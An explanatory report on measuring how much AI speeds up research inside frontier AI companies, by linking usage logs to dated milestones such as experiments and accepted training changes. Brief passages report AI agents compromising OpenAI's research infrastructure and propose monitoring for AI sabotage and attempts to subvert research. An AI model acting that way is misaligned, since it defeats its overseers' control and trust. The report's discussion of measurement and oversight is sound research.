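# Linking records of AI use to research results inside frontier AI companies

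## What is being linked, and why companies want the link

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their researchers use the companies' own models throughout the working day, and software automatically logs who used which model, when, for how long and how much. The companies also keep research records, which cover experiments, large training runs and the changes that end up in released models. Linking the two sets of records means matching their entries, so that an analyst can start from a particular improvement and find the AI work that went into it. The aim is to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies published many related figures in 2026, but most of them measure how much AI the staff use or how much code they produce, rather than how much faster the research goes.

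### How an improvement reaches a released model

Research scientists and research engineers do most of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes research scientists as the people who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. The roles overlap a good deal in practice.

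In a hypothetical laboratory of 40 researchers, one suspects that a model would learn faster if it were trained on the same data in a different order. Someone has to decide to pursue this idea before others in the queue. The researcher then writes the code or delegates it to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little prompting. Next, the researcher runs a small experiment, training one small model with the old ordering and one with the new, and watches both for signs of failure. The researcher then analyzes the results to determine whether the new model is really better or did well on one test by chance.

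If the gain looks real, the laboratory repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because a gain in a small model can vanish in a big one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, for example, teams of Claude agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An idea that still works at larger sizes goes into the core training run, the large run that produces a model meant for release. The model then goes through further training and safety testing before it is released.

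OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account from inside a company and adds that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop. This matters for measurement because AI helps more with some steps than others. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse than they are at choosing what to pursue. A laboratory could therefore become very fast at the middle stages and still be held back by its ideas or its computing power.

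### The two records

The usage log, or telemetry, is the automatic record of AI use. An entry in the invented laboratory's log might read: researcher 17, coding agent, 3 March, 10:05 to 13:40, 2.1 million tokens. A continuous piece of work like this between a person and an agent is called a session. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, roughly a short word or part of one, and companies usually log and bill AI use by the number of tokens.

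Companies usually record research events in several systems: an experiment tracker, a code repository, and a list of the changes that went into each core training run. An entry might read "experiment 412, new data ordering, started 3 March at 15:00, accepted for larger test on 9 March". The acceptance is a research milestone, meaning a dated, countable research event. A join matches records of AI use to these research entries. In this example, it links the morning's session to the afternoon's experiment and to the acceptance six days later.

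The usage log alone doesn't show whether those three and a half hours produced an accepted improvement or a script that researcher 17 threw away, or whether the work would have happened without AI. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The company says work of this kind wouldn't have been done without AI, so the fixes, though presumably useful, didn't necessarily speed up the improvement of its models by four years.

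The research record has the opposite gap. If it shows twice as many completed experiments in August as in January, the cause could be more staff, more chips, a switch to smaller experiments, or AI. A list of experiments isn't enough to tell which.

Each number can be placed in a sequence of inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are researchers' hours, AI use, data and compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). The process is the work done with them, such as writing code and running experiments. The outputs are improvements that make it into a core training run and, eventually, better models. Laboratories can compare models from different dates using a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The usage log covers AI use, while the research record covers the process and the improvements that make it into a core training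 run.

Measures further along this sequence are closer to what people care about, but the events they count are rarer and happen later. A laboratory merges code every day but finishes a core training run only occasionally. This is probably why so much of the published evidence concerns process. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither figure measures how much faster the models improved.

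### Researcher uplift and overall research speed-up

Researcher uplift and overall research speed-up are different quantities, but people often quote one as if it were the other. Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher achieves with AI than without it. Overall research speed-up is how many times faster the laboratory's models improve because of AI, with compute and staff also counted as inputs.

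A bakery shows the difference between uplift and overall speedup. A baker who makes one batch at a time spends an hour mixing and shaping the dough, and the bread then spends an hour in the oven. A machine that cuts the handwork to 15 minutes gives the baker an uplift of 4, but a batch now takes 75 minutes instead of 120, so the bakery as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.6. Even a machine that did the handwork instantly could only double the output unless the bakery bought another oven, and the equivalent of the oven in AI research is mostly compute.

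Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the argument in the other direction and asks how large the uplift must be if AI has doubled a laboratory's overall progress. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double, and Cotra works with a range of two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, which in a standard economic model gives

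$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^{1/2} \times C^{1/2}$$

where $L$ is labour and $C$ is compute for experiments. With $C$ fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra ends up at an uplift of perhaps 10, and calls the figure very uncertain.

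The amount of extra labour needed to speed up progress is very uncertain, largely because the exponents are uncertain. Tripling the rate of progress would take about five times the labour if the exponents were two thirds for labour and one third for compute, but 27 times if they were reversed. Still, as long as compute is a real constraint, doubling overall progress seems to require a good deal more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as giving a researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more than a team of ten would provide, because ten people working together rarely achieve ten times as much as one.

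### Why the answer matters

Toner and colleagues describe two dangers in automating AI research. People would understand and control less of the process, and they would have less time to respond to the results. Research could also accelerate greatly inside a company before outsiders noticed. When the workshop met in July 2025, outsiders relied almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Toner and colleagues caution that new evidence may not settle the debate, because experts who disagree about where automation leads also hold different assumptions about how AI research works and may interpret the same evidence differently.

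Anthropic has tied a safety commitment to the answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

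- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- Much of that doubling could plausibly come from AI taking over research or engineering work, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally better productivity, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

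Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means a factor of about 81 in a single year. In a note on the policy's April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) said that readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but that the intended meaning was doubling the rate of progress in capabilities.

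Anthropic now says it has met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company disclosed the determination on 10 November 2026 in an amended filing for its share offering, and based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In the filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Benchmark scores are available only once a model exists, months after the research behind it. Dated milestones from inside the laboratory are available sooner, and if they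 are linked to records of AI use, they also bear on the condition about cause, which a capability index alone can't address.

Some of the data for this link may soon exist for other reasons. Anthropic's planned measures at this threshold include an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. The stated purpose is security, but logs that complete would also contain much of what is needed to connect AI use to research results.

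OpenAI has a target rather than a threshold: to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. It says it reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also argues that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. Such a requirement would need agreed measures, and OpenAI describes its own measures as preliminary.

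### What Chan and colleagues propose to track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) contains the fullest list of candidate metrics. It proposes 14, covering how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the main existing evidence, are inadequate because most of the relevant ones test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. Benchmarks also usually have an AI working alone on a well-defined task, whereas real research has vague goals and involves people.

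| Source of the data | What Chan and colleagues would track |
|---|---|
| Experiments on AI systems | Scores on AI research tasks; the same tasks done by people, by AI and by mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and productivity gains; the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions |
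| Daily operations | Researchers' time by activity; defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| The organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; compute by activity; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do with and without human approval |

They want companies to start tracking these metrics, governments to build channels for confidential reporting, and outside groups to estimate what they can from public sources. They think no single metric is good enough and that the value comes from reading several together.

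None of the 14 metrics directly links AI use to research milestones. The count of defects comes closest, because a company would have to tag each piece of AI-generated work and track what happened to it. Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. The automation metrics they consider relatively straightforward for companies are headcount, the distribution of compute and compute's share of spending, all of which describe inputs.

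### Why the link is hard to read

Companies can easily log AI use but have difficulty measuring research progress, and both have grown along with compute. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 and rose along with use of its coding agent, Codex, but it notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

An analyst can't determine from the invented laboratory's monthly totals whether agents contributed to the rise in experiments. Between January and August, the staff stays at 40, agent running time rises fivefold, compute doubles, and experiments go from 200 a month to 400. A sceptic attributes the whole increase to the new chips, because experiments per unit of compute haven't changed. A colleague replies that 40 people could never have set up and watched 400 experiments a month by hand, and that without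 agents half the new chips would have stood idle.

Linked records would narrow the dispute. Long agent sessions and very little staff time behind most of the extra 200 experiments would support the colleague's account, whereas records showing that researchers set most of them up by hand would support the sceptic's. Either way, we could still only guess what the 40 would have managed without any agents. So far the two have argued only about the number of experiments, which could double without the next model being any better.

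## Choosing research milestones that can be counted

The sceptic and the colleague in the invented laboratory cannot settle anything until they agree on what to count, because different counts from the same company can lead to very different conclusions. At Anthropic, for example, merged code per engineer has risen eightfold, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate.

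### What makes a milestone usable

A milestone should meet six conditions before anyone uses its count as evidence of speed:

- It has a date, which is the day the event happened and not the day someone wrote it up.
- A written rule settles what counts, so that two people who go through the same records separately reach the same total.
- The rule will mean the same thing next year, after the company has bought faster chips and changed its tools.
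- The company records the event whether or not anyone used AI.
- Staff can't easily raise the count without doing more research.
- A higher count usually goes with better models.

Companies can easily undercount work done without AI, because people working by hand often leave no records, while coding agents tend to leave them automatically. Suppose researchers in the invented laboratory ran 50 experiments by hand in January and never entered them in the tracker, but by August agents were entering every experiment. The tracker would show the number of experiments doubling from 200 to 400, when it actually rose from 250 to 400, a factor of 1.6.

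A public contest to train a small language model in the least time comes close to meeting all six conditions. Each record is a new version of the training code that beats the previous best time. METR (2026) found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The average record cut the time by a little over 4%, but the records differ enormously in importance. One introduced Muon, a training method that the makers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. METR therefore also graded each record by how non-obvious its idea was, reserving the top grade for new research that others adopted widely.

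A frontier developer could copy this register, with its dated entries, links to the code and grades, but it has no equivalent of the stopwatch, because no single number shows within minutes whether a change will improve a large model. The milestones it could count instead are more awkward to use, and the easiest to count are generally the least closely related to model quality.

### Merged lines of code

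A company's code repository stores its shared code and records the date and author of every change. A usable measure is the number of lines added or altered in merged changes, which are those added to the shared code, normally after a review. The count excludes automatically generated files and code copied from elsewhere, and is available within days.

The best-known series of this kind is Anthropic's count of lines of code merged per engineer per day, which rose eightfold. Anthropic reports that the figure stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In one place the company compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, and in another it compares current output with 2021–2025. Any year from 2021 to 2024 would give the same baseline, but including 2025 raises it, so eight times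 that baseline would be more than eight times the 2024 level.

Output per person also depends on who is counted. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, restates the figure per contributor, and contributors can include people who aren't engineers. Suppose 20 people in the invented laboratory each merge 100 lines a day in January. By August they merge 400 each, and ten colleagues who had never merged anything now merge 100 each with an agent's help. Total output has risen from 2,000 lines to 9,000, or 4.5 times, but output per contributor has only tripled because the newcomers lower the average. A laboratory should publish total output, the number of contributors and total headcount so readers can calculate whichever ratio they need.

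Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It adds that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count. But the count can rise with little benefit even if nobody is padding it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. Merging filters out throwaway scripts, but reviewers usually check whether a change works, not whether anyone needed it. AI-written code may also take more lines to do the same job.

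Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about one billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Software was probably not improving 14 times as fast. METR (2026) likewise considers code production difficult to map to research productivity, though Kwa argues that the eightfold figure still implies a researcher uplift of more than two.

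Weighting changes by the effort they represent is a partial remedy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried this on 7,524 pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for merging. Three AI models read each pull request's description, line counts and a sample of its changes, then estimated the hours of work it took. Epoch AI used the middle estimate and divided the hours among the people and days involved. It also excluded six pull requests whose code came from elsewhere or had already been counted, which models can't detect when they look at one pull request at a time.

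Estimated hours are a better measure than line counts, since a long file of routine code might represent very little work. But they still measure how much work a change would have taken, not its value, so Anthropic's 800 bug fixes would score very highly. A laboratory that uses this method also has to rescore its old changes whenever it replaces the models that estimate the hours. Otherwise, a difference between the models' estimates may look like a change in productivity.

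### Training runs and experiments

The job scheduler, the software that assigns computing jobs to chips, records every training run as it starts, so launched runs can be counted without delay. A launched run can be defined as a job that trains a model and uses more than a set minimum of compute, with restarts after a crash counted as part of the original run. However, the scheduler doesn't record whether a run was worth launching, and the number of launches can change for reasons that have little to do with research productivity.

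A monthly count of launches would have mixed together several different changes at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI reports that most of the reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra-class models between then and 6 August, measured by the chips they used, were meant to test safety and security improvements. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) On 7 August it restricted Astra further. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Total compute barely changed, even though researchers were now working on different models.

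An experiment is a better unit to count because it has a purpose. Researchers record what they tested and what they found in the experiment tracker, which can provide a completion date days or weeks after launch. OpenAI has tracked roughly this kind of measure, the number of experiments per active experimenter, since January 2025.

The word "active" makes the series harder to interpret. If agents let people who never ran experiments run one or two, the average per active experimenter may fall even though the laboratory does more research. The average may also rise with no extra research if occasional experimenters stop. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so experiments per researcher could change quite differently. The series also reached its record in August, when work moved away from Astra. If the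 replacement work came in smaller pieces, that alone would have raised the count. This is speculative, and the count had been rising all year, but a breakdown by model size would show whether it happened.

### What counts as one experiment

A sweep is a set of runs that tries many settings of the same thing. A researcher who tests ten learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each step of training, from ten random starting points launches 100 runs to answer one question. The tracker may show one experiment or 100, depending on how the researcher set up the sweep. Agents make this ambiguity worse, because setting up 100 runs now takes a researcher hardly more time than setting up one. If a laboratory counts runs, a rise from 200 one month to 400 the next could mean that people asked 100 questions in each month but used four runs per question instead of two.

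The question is a more stable unit. Each question has one written hypothesis and one planned comparison, however many runs it takes. The invented laboratory counts questions this way to get its 200 and 400, and it stores the number of runs separately. Staff could still split one question into five, so someone needs to read a random sample of entries each month and merge those that belong to the same question.

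Weighting experiments by compute stops a five-minute test from counting as much as a week on thousands of chips, but the weighted total is simply the laboratory's experimental compute. It rises whenever new chips arrive, and it falls when a researcher finds a way to answer the same question with a tenth of the compute, even though that is an improvement.

The laboratory can avoid most of this by reporting small, medium and large experiments separately and never adding them up. It could define a large experiment as one that uses at least 1% of the compute of the latest core training run. If the threshold were a fixed amount of compute, its meaning would change over time, because an experiment that counted as large two years ago may be routine today. A relative threshold also shifts, since the same experiment can drop from large to medium when the core run grows, so the tracker should keep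 the raw compute figures and let analysts recalculate.

Failed experiments need different labels for negative results and invalid runs. If a new data ordering turns out to be no better than the old one, the experiment has answered its question and belongs in the count, unlike a run that crashed or a comparison spoiled by a bug. Leaving out negative results would punish careful researchers and hide the share of ideas that work, which is worth tracking. A commenter on Kwa's note described a team that can now test product ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before. Counting that team's completed tests would show a large gain that counting its successful ideas would not.

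Abandoned runs are harder to classify. Researchers often stop a run early because it is clearly underperforming, which is good practice, particularly if an agent monitoring the run spots the problem on the first day. Other runs end because priorities changed or everyone forgot about them. A laboratory can count an early stop as completed if the researcher wrote down the stopping condition beforehand and the run met it. Any experiment with no verdict after 30 days then closes automatically as abandoned. The laboratory should publish the abandoned total alongside the completed one, because agents that can start experiments with little effort may also leave many more unfinished.

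### Larger replications and accepted changes

The experiment tracker can also record which results hold up at larger scale, if each larger test is linked to the original. To count, a result might have to be tested with at least ten times the original compute and beat the current method at that size by more than a margin the team set in advance. This confirmation usually comes weeks or months after the original result. Compute limits this count more than any earlier one, because every replication uses chips that could have gone to another idea. The count would stay flat at a laboratory with plenty of good ideas but no spare chips.

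A change accepted into a core training run is probably the best single milestone for linking to AI use. It belongs in the model registry, a catalogue of trained models and what went into each. Each acceptance has a date and requires a deliberate decision, which is expensive enough to make the count difficult to pad. A usable definition is a distinct change to the data, the training method or the model's design that appears in the settings of a core training run and was absent from the previous one. Experiment 412 was accepted on 9 March only for a larger test. Its new data ordering would count if it went into the core run, perhaps in June.

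Accepted changes still vary widely in value, and a team can present one change as three. The laboratory can reduce both problems by requiring an estimate of each change's gain when it accepts the change. The most convenient unit is the compute saved for the same performance. Three changes that save 10%, 5% and 2% reduce the compute needed to 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84 of the original, and splitting one of them into smaller parts leaves that total unchanged. Multiplying the savings this way assumes that the changes work independently, which is often untrue. Two fixes for the same weakness, for example, may together save little more than either alone. The laboratory can check the combined estimate by training a smaller model with all the changes and comparing the actual saving with the predicted one.

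Small counts cause a different problem. Suppose the invented laboratory accepts 12 changes in one half-year and 18 in the next, a ratio of 1.5. If acceptances arrive at random around some underlying rate, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.1, so the underlying rate could have fallen by a quarter or tripled. Two major releases followed by three also give a ratio of 1.5, but the same rough calculation gives a range from about a quarter to nine. Five events are too few for any statistical method to estimate the change precisely, so one more release than last year is not enough evidence to announce an acceleration. A laboratory can pool several years or use the estimated gains as well as the count, and it can look for changes in the more frequent milestones that come before acceptance.

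Some important research events are never recorded. OpenAI uses a taxonomy by Epoch AI to sort research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Repositories and schedulers mostly capture building and running. The decision that made the rest worthwhile may have been made in an informal conversation. A short form recording who proposed the idea, when, and whether it came from a published paper or a rival's product would recover some of this information, although people often misremember where ideas came from.

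Secrecy also creates gaps. If the laboratory restricts knowledge of its most valuable project to six people, that project's changes may be missing from the general register, which will then understate progress in the area where it was greatest. The project's team can instead enter a code name, a date and an estimated gain without describing the method, which is better than having no entry.

### Gains in a released model

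A released model is the end product of the research process, and all the other milestones are proxies for it. Counting releases is of little use because a company can divide the same progress among two models or five. Analysts therefore measure how much each model has improved, most often with a capability index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. They take each model's date from the model registry and its score from the company's evaluation database, then calculate the rate of improvement in points per year.

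METR used Anthropic's version of this index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the preceding period, which began in March 2024. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Because the estimate varies this much, it is stronger evidence that progress has sped up than it is for any particular multiple.

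Individual scores are also imprecise. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is about 3 points wide, and the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is almost 7. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the two intervals correspond to roughly three and six months of progress. An analyst therefore can't establish from one release that a laboratory has sped up, and even with several releases can date the change only loosely.

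An index can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code until early 2025. So coding agents could hardly have caused this near-doubling in the index's pace.

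The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Anthropic cites METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete, which used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. In hours, steady doubling always seems to be accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step, it is a straight line, and the change from seven months to four is an acceleration of 1.75 times. Epoch AI therefore takes logarithms of task length when it tests for acceleration, and it uses four measures of capability. A company that adopts an index as its endpoint should choose the scale before looking at the results.

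A more basic obstacle to keeping the index's meaning constant is that models reach the maximum score on its tests. Anthropic says that models went from low single digits to near the maximum on one standard software benchmark in two years, and from about 20% to the maximum on a test of reproducing published research in 15 months. A benchmark that every new model passes can't measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Companies have to keep adding harder tests, and they should run several older models on each new test so that old and new results can be placed on the same scale.

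Even a well-maintained index covers mainly work with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises this as a limitation of METR's evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the point much more strongly, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time at those companies with the length implied by the models' index scores. The implied length is 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google.

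A constant gap wouldn't matter much for measuring acceleration, because the index would still rise at the same rate as real usefulness. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations would predict. If that continues, an index will overstate the acceleration in useful ability. Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks people give to agents change as the agents improve.

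In its November 2026 report, OpenAI lists an index it calls OpenAI ECI alongside two earlier measures, lines of code changed and research experiments, and describes all three as outputs. Publishing them together is useful because readers can compare the earlier measures with the index. Calling code and experiments outputs is more questionable, since they are part of the research process.

### Why early counts outrun late ones

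The early counts rise faster mainly because they measure the very steps that AI speeds up. Take a project that needs six weeks of coding and six weeks of everything else, such as choosing the idea, waiting for chips and interpreting results. If coding becomes three times faster, it takes two weeks, and the project takes eight weeks instead of twelve. Half the work is three times faster and the whole is 1.5 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing and also describes the bakery's oven. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole speeds up by

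$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 1/2$ and $s = 3$, the overall speedup is $1/(1/2 + 1/6) = 1.5$. Coding eight times faster ($s = 8$) would raise it only to about 1.8.

The remaining work also becomes a larger share of the total, growing in the example from half of the project to six weeks out of eight, or three quarters. Tripling the speed of coding a second time would save only another week and a third, a further speedup of 1.2 times. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

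Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but the eightfold figure suggests that it has changed. Commenters on Kwa's note worked out that if coding had been half the job and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise means that engineers are writing more code for each result, doing different work, or both. People do more of a task when it takes less time. Some of the extra work is valuable, but presumably less so than the work they chose to do when coding took longer.

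Delay widens the difference in growth between early and late counts when growth has only just begun. Suppose experiments in the invented laboratory were level until January and then grew by the same percentage each month, doubling by August. If an accepted change usually comes from an experiment two months earlier, August's acceptances come from June's 330 or so experiments. With an unchanged success rate, accepted changes would have grown 1.6 times while experiments doubled. If experiments had been growing at that pace for years, accepted changes would have doubled too, despite the delay. A late count that trails an early one might be about to catch up or might be held back by a bottleneck, and the laboratory has to watch both counts for longer than the delay to find out which.

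### Definitions a laboratory could adopt

The thresholds below are starting points. A laboratory can choose others, as long as it writes them down before looking at the results and recalculates the old figures whenever it changes them.

| Milestone | Source of the record | Rule for counting one | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | Code repository | A line added or altered in a merged change, excluding generated and copied code | Days | Rises with cheap, low-value code |
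| Training run launched | Job scheduler | A training job above a minimum size; restarts belong to the original run | None | Depends on chips and includes pointless runs |
| Experiment completed | Experiment tracker | One written question with a verdict, positive or negative, however many runs it took | Days to weeks | Staff can split questions |
| Result replicated at larger scale | Experiment tracker, linked to the original | A gain above a preset margin with at least ten times the compute | Weeks to months | Limited by spare compute |
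| Change accepted into a core training run | Model registry | A distinct change absent from the previous core run, with an estimated compute saving | Months | Few events; gains may overlap |
| Gain in a released model | Model registry and evaluation database | Rise in a capability index since the previous core model, on a scale fixed in advance | Months to a year | Imprecise, and favours tasks with clear answers |

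## Recording how researchers use AI

Once a laboratory has chosen its milestones, it also needs a consistent measure of AI use. Logging is automatic, but choosing a unit is harder. Tokens, dollars, hours, agents, sessions and days can each rise or fall while the research stays the same, and they often change at different rates.

### One morning in six units

A useful log entry records the researcher, the tool, the model version, the start and finish times, and the number of tokens the model read and wrote. In the invented laboratory, researcher 17's session on 3 March lasted 3 hours 35 minutes and used 2.1 million tokens. The model read 2 million of those, at an invented price of $2 per million, and wrote the other 100,000, at an invented price of $10 per million. The main agent started three subagents to do parts of the job, and each ran for an hour. The main agent also spent 95 minutes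 waiting for a test to finish.

| Unit | Researcher 17's morning | What can change the figure while the research stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.1 million | Longer reasoning; agents that reread more text |
| Cost at public prices | $5 | Price cuts; a switch to a more expensive model |
| Agent running time | 0.45 to 0.82 agent-workdays | Faster models; idle agents; the rule for subagents |
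| Agents at once | Peak of 4 | Software that splits jobs among subagents |
| Sessions | 1, or 4 with subagents | The length of the pause that ends a session |
| Days of use | 1 | Very little |

The running time is 0.45 agent-workdays for the main agent alone and 0.82 with the subagents. Without waiting time, the total with subagents is 0.63.

Token totals are so large partly because an agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually rereads the whole conversation. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) excludes this rereading by counting only output tokens, the ones the model writes. By that measure, median use among active users in the company's research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared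 with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal. Output tokens still rise when a newer model reasons longer about the same question, and staff can easily inflate them if the company ranks people by tokens.

Cost combines the use of large and small models in one figure and gives more weight to the expensive ones. But if the price of researcher 17's model halved, the same session would cost $2.50, and a laboratory whose habits hadn't changed would seem to have halved its AI use. Analysts can correct for this by applying one month's prices to every month, as economists do to remove inflation, but they then have to invent a price for any model that didn't exist in that month. Public prices also include the seller's margin, so they don't show what a company pays to run its own models.

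Running time falls when a faster model finishes the same job sooner, and it rises when someone leaves an agent idling overnight. A laboratory can reduce this ambiguity by separately logging the time an agent spends writing, running tools and waiting. The number of agents running at once depends heavily on how the software divides work. If an update hands parts of each job to four subagents, the peak might rise from one to five even though the researcher typed the same request. A daily peak is also the same whether five agents ran together for a minute or an afternoon.

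Session counts depend on what ends a session. An hour's lunch break splits a session in two if sessions end after 30 minutes of inactivity, but not if they end after two hours. Days of use are the hardest to distort, because each day counts once however much someone uses AI, but the figure stops rising once everybody uses AI every day.

New tools can distort measurements of AI use in any unit. If researchers move to an agent that doesn't yet report to the central log, their use appears to fall. When the laboratory connects that agent, logged use jumps even if researchers' habits haven't changed. OpenAI says its metrics cover most but not all use because its researchers' tools change so quickly. A laboratory should therefore keep a dated list of the tools its log covers.

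### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI publishes unusually detailed figures on its own researchers' use of AI. Its September 2026 report covers the period up to mid-August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) give the main figures from its November update. The dollar amounts are what each researcher's use would cost at API prices, the public rates that developers pay to use the models in their own software.

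| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's use per day | Over $600 | $2,400 (October) |
| 90th percentile of use per day | Over $7,000 | $23,000 (October) |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |

Park's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a Korean account of the September report, puts the median at $0 a day in the first week of January. That week is a poor baseline because many people were probably on holiday and because growth from zero can't be expressed as a multiple.

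Median spending quadrupled between mid-August and October, while running time rose by a factor of about 1.8. Taken at face value, these figures imply that an hour of agent time cost roughly twice as much in October as in August. The comparison is rough, because the spending figure is a median and the running time an average, and OpenAI may have calculated the two running-time figures differently. But it fits OpenAI's explanation, reported by EconoTimes, that the possible causes of the increase in spending included more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. A fourfold rise in spending could therefore come with a much smaller rise in the amount of work researchers delegate.

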